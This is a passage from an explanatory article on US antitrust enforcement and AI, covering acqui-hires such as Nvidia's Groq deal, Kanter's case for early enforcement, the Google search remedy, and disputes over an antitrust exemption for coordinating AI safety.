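Microsoft did not have to report the deal, even though the sum was more than five times the reporting threshold of about $119 million, because the reporting law covers only purchases of voting shares or assets. Microsoft did not buy Inflection's shares, its non-exclusive licence left Inflection free to license its models to others, and employees do not normally count as assets.

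British law is more flexible. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority treated the deal as a merger and cleared it, finding that Inflection was unlikely to become a significant competitor. Inflection's chatbot had stopped gaining users, and the company had limited ability to raise money to develop its model, according to Caminade, Kirk Fair and colleagues (2025), in *Acquihires in the Technology Sector*. So a deal can escape American review without harming competition. But a start-up may be weak partly because computing power is so expensive, in which case that cost had already harmed competition before anyone hired the staff.

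### Nvidia and Groq

Nvidia's deal with Groq in December 2025 raised a more serious competition problem. Groq designed chips for inference, which means running finished models, and was trying to take business from Nvidia. Nvidia got a non-exclusive licence and hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross. Reuters put the price at $17 billion, while senators put it at $20 billion. Most of Groq's software engineers and hardware designers also moved to Nvidia, according to the Miami Herald, and Groq did not file the deal for antitrust review.

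Warren and Blumenthal (2026), in a letter to Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that the licence may be non-exclusive in name only, because chip designs go out of date quickly and the people who would have improved Groq's now work for Nvidia. Another company could license the technology but would get much less for its money. The senators also cited reports that talks between OpenAI and Groq ended after the deal, and that OpenAI then agreed to buy inference capacity from Nvidia.

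According to the same letter, Nvidia announced a processor using Groq's technology in March 2026, less than three months after the deal. This helps Nvidia's case, because "killer acquisition" usually means that the buyer shelves the target's product, and Nvidia did not do that. Customers may have got the technology sooner but lost an independent supplier.

Nvidia called its Groq deal "a prime example of the American system working as designed". Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, points out that Nvidia is defending the result without answering whether it chose the structure to avoid review. The Justice Department opened its investigation soon after the announcement and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. The department could seek a fine but is unlikely to try to undo the deal.

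### The senators' letter and the agencies' response

In February 2026 Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal asked both agencies to scrutinize acqui-hires and to block or reverse any that broke the law. The Senate letter described deals that had become much larger since Inflection:

| Start-up | Buyer and date | Reported price | What the buyer got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft, March 2024 | about $650 million | Access to its models and most of its staff |
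| Scale AI | Meta, June 2025 | over $14 billion | A 49% stake and the chief executive |
| Windsurf | Google, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | A non-exclusive licence, two founders and the research team |
| Groq | Nvidia, December 2025 | $20 billion | A non-exclusive licence, the founder, the president and other staff |

The letter also mentioned inquiries into Inflection, Amazon's deal with Adept and Google's with Character.AI, but no resulting lawsuits. Its main legal argument was a federal rule under which enforcers must disregard any device used to avoid compliance and look at the substance of a transaction. The senators paraphrased the rule as covering "antitrust law" in general, but it concerns the duty to report mergers, so breaking it leads mainly to fines. A company can also reply that hiring people and taking a non-exclusive licence is not in substance an acquisition.

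FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had already said in January that the agency was "beginning to examine these acqui-hires", according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). In March the FTC's top antitrust official said the deals appeared designed solely to avoid reporting requirements, according to Koenig's *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (2026). Gail Slater, Kanter's successor at the Justice Department and one of the two people the senators had written to, announced her departure eight days after the letter, according to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026).

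The director of the FTC's Bureau of Competition has suggested closing the gap by counting people as "assets" under the reporting rules, according to McKee and Alhorr's *Acquihires and Labor Markets* (2026), an account of an American Bar Association panel. Kanter's comparison with steel suggests a similar approach. But under the Clayton Act, human labour is not a commodity, which would make the proposal difficult to defend in court. Meanwhile, the deals have continued. In August 2026 Google proposed a $1.5 billion deal for the technology and staff of Mechanize, which builds virtual environments for training AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026).

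### The case for acqui-hires

Two of the four panelists, a Google economist and a lawyer at a firm that defends companies, rejected the main theories of harm. They argued that many start-ups could not have competed alone, and that these deals free engineers from noncompete agreements. The economist added that it is odd to accuse companies of holding down pay when AI researchers earn so much. That is a fair objection to the claim that star researchers are underpaid, but a company could overpay them to keep them from a competitor.

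Christopher Stanton of Harvard Business School offered some evidence against hoarding. Employees who arrive through acqui-hires are about 25% more likely to leave in a given year than those the company hired directly. The absolute difference is smaller. If 12% of direct hires left each year, 15% of acqui-hired employees would leave and 85% would stay. Stanton also said that choosing particular people, rather than taking a whole company, reduces the risk of losing them, so the 25% figure may overstate departures from the newer deals.

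Caminade and colleagues, who work for an economics consultancy, cite research by Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein finding that investors in Inflection, Character.AI and Scale were well compensated. But investors in Prompt AI, whose staff went to Apple, reportedly did not recover all their money. Employees who do not get a job offer may also lose out, which could make it harder for start-ups to recruit.

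The same research suggests that stricter merger enforcement encouraged these deals by making ordinary acquisitions harder. If so, Kanter's policy helped create the problem he complained about. In August 2025, after leaving office, he argued in the *Financial Times* that billion-dollar acqui-hires were bad for competition. Reviewing them like mergers would close the loophole, but it would also make it harder for investors in struggling start-ups to recover their money. Caminade and colleagues give the example of Android, which was close to shutting down before Google bought it and brought it to a mass market. Android also became one of the main ways Google secured its position in search, where Kanter's division later proved it had an illegal monopoly.

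## Why Kanter wanted enforcers to act early, and the case against

Kanter made his case for early enforcement in pieces, over about fifteen months. It rests on four premises:

1. Monopolists have most reason to block rivals when technology is changing. In August 2024 he told CNBC that they have "the greatest incentive during those inflection points to stifle competition".
2. Markets that depend on scale and data can tip towards one or a few firms, as he said on CNBC in May 2023.
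3. AI was already about as competitive as it would get. In his June 2024 *Financial Times* interview he put it "at the high-water mark of competition, not the floor", as Mintz quoted him.
4. Enforcers who act in time can use lighter remedies. In the same interview he said that the beauty of stepping in "in real time" is that "you can be less invasive", according to PYMNTS.

If all four are right, a monopolist will try to shut rivals out just before the market settles, and enforcers who wait until afterwards will need a drastic remedy to reopen it.

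By June, Kanter was making the claim about the high-water mark more firmly. At the University of Chicago that April, he had said only that if a few companies held most of the data, this "may become the high water mark for competition", according to the transcript in ProMarket.

### Standard Oil, AT&T and Microsoft

Kanter's main evidence was historical. In his Stanford speech, he said that antitrust enforcement "at moments of industrial evolution spurs innovation in its wake" and gave three examples. In all three, the government sued a company that had been dominant for years.

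| Company | Dominant by | Government sued | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | about 1880 | 1906 | Supreme Court upheld a break-up in 1911 |
| AT&T | the 1930s at the latest | 1974 | Settlement in 1982, break-up in 1984 |
| Microsoft | the early 1990s | 1998 | Appeal ruling in 2001, limits on its conduct from 2002 |

Standard Oil had controlled around 90% of American refining, but its share had fallen to roughly two thirds by 1911 because new oilfields brought in competitors. The break-up probably sped up a decline that had already begun. AT&T's monopoly was much more durable, and its break-up did more to end it. Although both cases ended in the kind of drastic remedy that Kanter hoped to avoid, they show that late action can open a market, but not that earlier action would have worked better.

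The government had tried a lighter remedy on AT&T. It sued in 1949, and the 1956 settlement left the company whole but made it license thousands of patents, mostly for free. The licenses helped other companies build electronics businesses, but the telephone monopoly lasted another 28 years.

Microsoft is Kanter's best example. In the mid-1990s it feared that Netscape's web browser would let software run on any operating system, which would make Windows less important. It used contracts with computer makers and internet providers to keep Netscape out. The appeals court held that a monopolist may not "squash nascent, albeit unproven, competitors at will". Gail Slater quoted that line in *Assistant Attorney General Gail Slater Delivers Keynote*, a September 2025 speech on AI.

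This supports the first premise, but the government's timing was still poor. It sued about three years after Microsoft began its campaign, and Netscape agreed to sell itself to AOL six months later. Kanter credits the case with opening up the modern digital economy. That is plausible, since court supervision would have made it harder for Microsoft to treat Google as it had treated Netscape. But the internet was also growing very quickly on its own.

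Mergers offer better examples of early action. The *Financial Times* article that accuses cloud companies of steering AI development also praises the FTC for suing to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, the chip designer. The article argues that Google can now compete with Nvidia in AI chips because Arm stayed independent. That gives the FTC too much credit, because Google was using its own AI chips by 2015, five years before Nvidia made its offer.

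The FTC acted much later against Meta. It let the company buy Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, then sued in 2020. It lost in November 2025, when a judge found that Meta competed with TikTok and YouTube. An opinion article in the Oman Observer concluded that even strong evidence can look weak when enforcers act too late. A sceptic could instead conclude from the ruling that new competitors arrived without the FTC's help.

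### Has the market for AI models tipped?

The AI market had not tipped by late 2026. In March, Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that "concentration does not seem to be a problem here right now", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). He counted at least five frontier AI labs and said that every week one lab's model overtook another's on some benchmark. Anthropic had the top-ranked model in November, but OpenAI and Google had both held the lead earlier.

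Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was also falling fast. Falling prices are weaker evidence of competition than changes in who leads, since a monopolist may also cut prices when its costs fall.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put another limit on what the leaders can charge. In mid-2024 the best-known were Meta's, including Llama 3.1, which cost an estimated hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to *US authorities survey AI ecosystem through antitrust lens* (Roberts, 2024). By late 2026 the best were Chinese and some months behind the frontier. They are good enough for many businesses, but they offer less protection from high prices to a company that needs the strongest model or can't use a Chinese one.

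One reason the market has not tipped is that chatbots have weak network effects, since a chatbot does not become much more useful when other people use it too. In *Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter of the Antitrust Division Delivers Remarks*, a 2023 speech in Brussels, Kanter was describing platforms that connect different groups, such as app stores. Such platforms often start open to attract users and developers, and can close once they are large. He also explained that tipping is less likely if users can "multi-home", or use several platforms at once. Many businesses already do this with AI models, sending each task to whichever is cheapest or best. AI could become more like an app store if software makers start building for one company's assistant.

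Kanter's argument about scale holds up better. Suppose two developers each spend $6 billion a year on training. One has 60 million subscribers and the other 6 million, so training costs the first $100 per subscriber and the second $1,000. The smaller company has to charge more, find investors to cover its losses, or train a cheaper model. Baasch did not name his five labs, but the obvious candidates are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, the maker of Grok. All five already had models by Kanter's June 2024 interview. So far, Kanter has been wrong to suggest that rivalry among them would weaken, but he may have been right that few newcomers would join them.

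Baasch's evidence also concerns models, whereas Kanter was mainly worried about what developers need to build them. Developers can compete fiercely while their suppliers face little competition. In the 1990s dozens of companies fought to sell personal computers, while Microsoft and Intel, which supplied the operating system and the processor, made most of the money. Similarly, competition between AI labs increases demand for Nvidia's chips without giving anyone a substitute for them. *Antitrust & AI supply chains* considers the further risk that a firm with power in one layer will extend it to others. The survival of five strong labs does suggest that no supplier has yet managed to cut off a major developer, but it is much weaker evidence that start-ups could get enough chips to compete.

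### Acting before there is a monopoly

Section 2 is hard to use before a market tips, because monopolization requires monopoly power and no firm has it yet. The government can allege attempted monopolization instead, but it must then prove an intent to monopolize, anti-competitive conduct and a dangerous probability of success. That would be very hard to show against any one of five competing labs. Early action is more realistic against a merger, or against a company that already dominates a neighbouring market, such as Google in search or Nvidia in chips.

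Kanter thought enforcers had made their own job harder. AdExchanger quoted him as saying that they had felt obliged to use their "most powerful microscopes" on an exclusionary act before stopping it, and that they needed "a wider lens". The usual defence of such close scrutiny is that mistakes are costly. Suppose that stopping a harmless practice costs the economy $1 billion and leaving a harmful one alone costs $4 billion. Intervention is then worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 20%, because at 20% the expected cost of either mistake is $800 million.

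Kanter's premises would lower that threshold, because lighter remedies reduce the harm from a wrong intervention and tipping increases the harm from a missed monopoly. His opponents reply that a mistaken ruling becomes a precedent that binds other companies, while a real monopoly's high profits eventually attract competitors. In his farewell address, Kanter rejected the theory that the government should under-enforce the law "because markets always self-correct". This was a little unfair to his opponents, who need to believe only that markets correct themselves more often than courts do. In any case, a civil court must find that a violation is more likely than not, so it cannot rule against a company on a 20% chance. Merger law is more flexible because it lets courts block a deal for what it may do to competition.

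In a 2024 paper, the law professor Jonathan Barnett argued that regulators presumed large technology companies' practices were anti-competitive and left the companies to prove otherwise, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line*. Barnett (2026) called this "precrime antitrust" and saw "little basis for antitrust intervention at this stage" in generative AI. He shared Kanter's concern for creators but favoured a different remedy, stronger enforcement of copyright and other intellectual property rights.

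Kanter had partly answered the charge in Chicago, where he separated why society should worry about concentrated power from whether a particular company had broken the law. He called these "two distinct questions". His record supports him on this. He talked about AI in sweeping terms, but he never publicly accused a company of illegally controlling an AI input or asked a court to presume that one had.

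He did not bring a case over AI inputs either. His division investigated, hired specialists and held the Stanford workshop, where speakers included the president of AMD and the general counsel of the French AI developer Mistral. The division took public comments until 15 July, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Workshop on Promoting Competition in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The monopolization suits that MLex lists from his tenure concern advertising technology, smartphones, concert tickets and debit cards. He left office six months after his division took the lead on Nvidia, very little time for such an investigation. So he never tested his claim that acting early in AI would allow lighter remedies.

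### The Google search remedy

The closest test of early enforcement was the Google search case, which the first Trump administration filed in October 2020. When Kanter's division won it in August 2024, Cramer suggested on CNBC that new AI search products might make the victory irrelevant. Kanter replied that search was at perhaps its "most critical inflection point" in 15 years, so the new competitors needed protection.

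The judge, Amit Mehta, ruled on remedies in September 2025. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or to ban its payments to Apple and others, partly because AI companies were already a stronger threat to Google than any search company had been for decades. But he also extended the remedy to AI by barring exclusive deals for Google's Gemini assistant and including AI companies among the competitors entitled to Google's search data and results. Slater quoted Mehta's warning that Google "cannot use the same anticompetitive playbook" for generative AI.

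This action came late for search but early for AI assistants. It supports Kanter's view that a court can protect an emerging market without breaking up a company. But Mehta could do this only because the government had already proved that Google had an illegal monopoly in search. An enforcer worried about a new AI company would have no such ruling to build on.

The case also took nearly five years from complaint to remedy, and ChatGPT did not exist for the first two. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission, and Bill Baer, who once held Kanter's job, argued that the outcome showed that antitrust policies designed for "the relatively static industrial age" were inadequate. In *Google Decision Demonstrates Need to Overhaul Competition Policy for AI Era* (2025), they urged Congress to act quickly. They argued again in *Too little, too late* (2026) that slow, after-the-fact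 enforcement cannot keep pace with technology markets.

They agree with Kanter that delay is dangerous but disagree with him about the solution. Kanter said that AI needed no new antitrust statute, and in his farewell address he preferred enforcing competition to regulating monopolies. His own cases make that position hard to defend, because if proving monopolization takes four years, an enforcer can rarely step in "in real time" without a merger to challenge or new powers from Congress.

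Slater was closer to Kanter than to Baer and Wheeler. She compared regulation to a sledgehammer and antitrust to a scalpel, and wanted enforcers to stop companies from excluding rivals from the resources needed to build AI. She stressed that antitrust applies only after illegal conduct occurs, but said that "timely, limited" intervention could make broader regulation unnecessary.

### Large firms and competition with China

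Some of Kanter's opponents argue that the United States needs very large companies to compete with China. Sorkin raised a version of this argument with him in May 2023, citing Meta's complaint that regulating Meta would help the Chinese-owned TikTok. Kanter said he had heard people argue for tolerating monopolies at home and added, "I don't subscribe to that view." In August 2024 he told Cramer that relying on a small number of "national champions" was "antithetical to our free open market system". In his farewell address he called the argument a myth.

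These are mostly statements of principle, but Kanter made a more useful point in his farewell address. He said the country need not let a dominant American company mistreat a small American one in order to compete abroad. A contract that keeps an American chip start-up out of the market does not slow down Huawei. The objection is stronger against remedies that would leave a company with less money for research or data centres. AI's history supports both sides, since OpenAI and Anthropic began as start-ups but needed billions of dollars from the largest technology companies to reach the frontier.

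Slater also rejected the national-champions argument. In a September 2025 speech at Georgetown, she warned against backing monopolies in the name of national security, according to ML Strategies' *Assistant Attorney General Gail Slater's Keynote Address* (2025).

Omeed Assefi, who became acting head of the division after she left, has faced a newer version of the argument, in which companies cite China as a reason to cooperate. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese developers from copying their models. Assefi declined to comment on that arrangement. He wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" without unlawful collaboration, and said he was open to "creative solutions", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

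### Safety and the call for an antitrust exemption

Competition may also push developers to release systems before they are safe. At Stanford, Kanter mentioned the debates about AI safety and security but went straight on to competition. He did not say whether rivals should be free to cooperate on safety.

That became an active dispute in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development and an antitrust exemption that would let competitors coordinate it. He warned that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

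Companies have good reason to want legal protection for this. An agreement between rivals to hold back products can violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, even if the rivals mean well. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's argument that competition itself endangered public safety. Shared safety tests would be much easier to defend than an agreement to delay new models. For plans that fall between the two, companies can ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would sue.

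Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, said in a personal capacity that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an exemption. He thought they wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". By October the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and proposed structured safety talks instead. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether the law already allows genuine safety cooperation or whether such cooperation needs special protection.

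Amodei could be right about the danger even if the companies' motives are suspect. If he is, a developer that slows down alone mainly gives its competitors a lead. Congress could slow everyone down without private coordination by setting the same limits for every developer, and a company that obeys a federal law is not conspiring with its rivals. Such limits would also be easier to enforce while only a few companies control the most advanced chips, the same concentration that worried Kanter.
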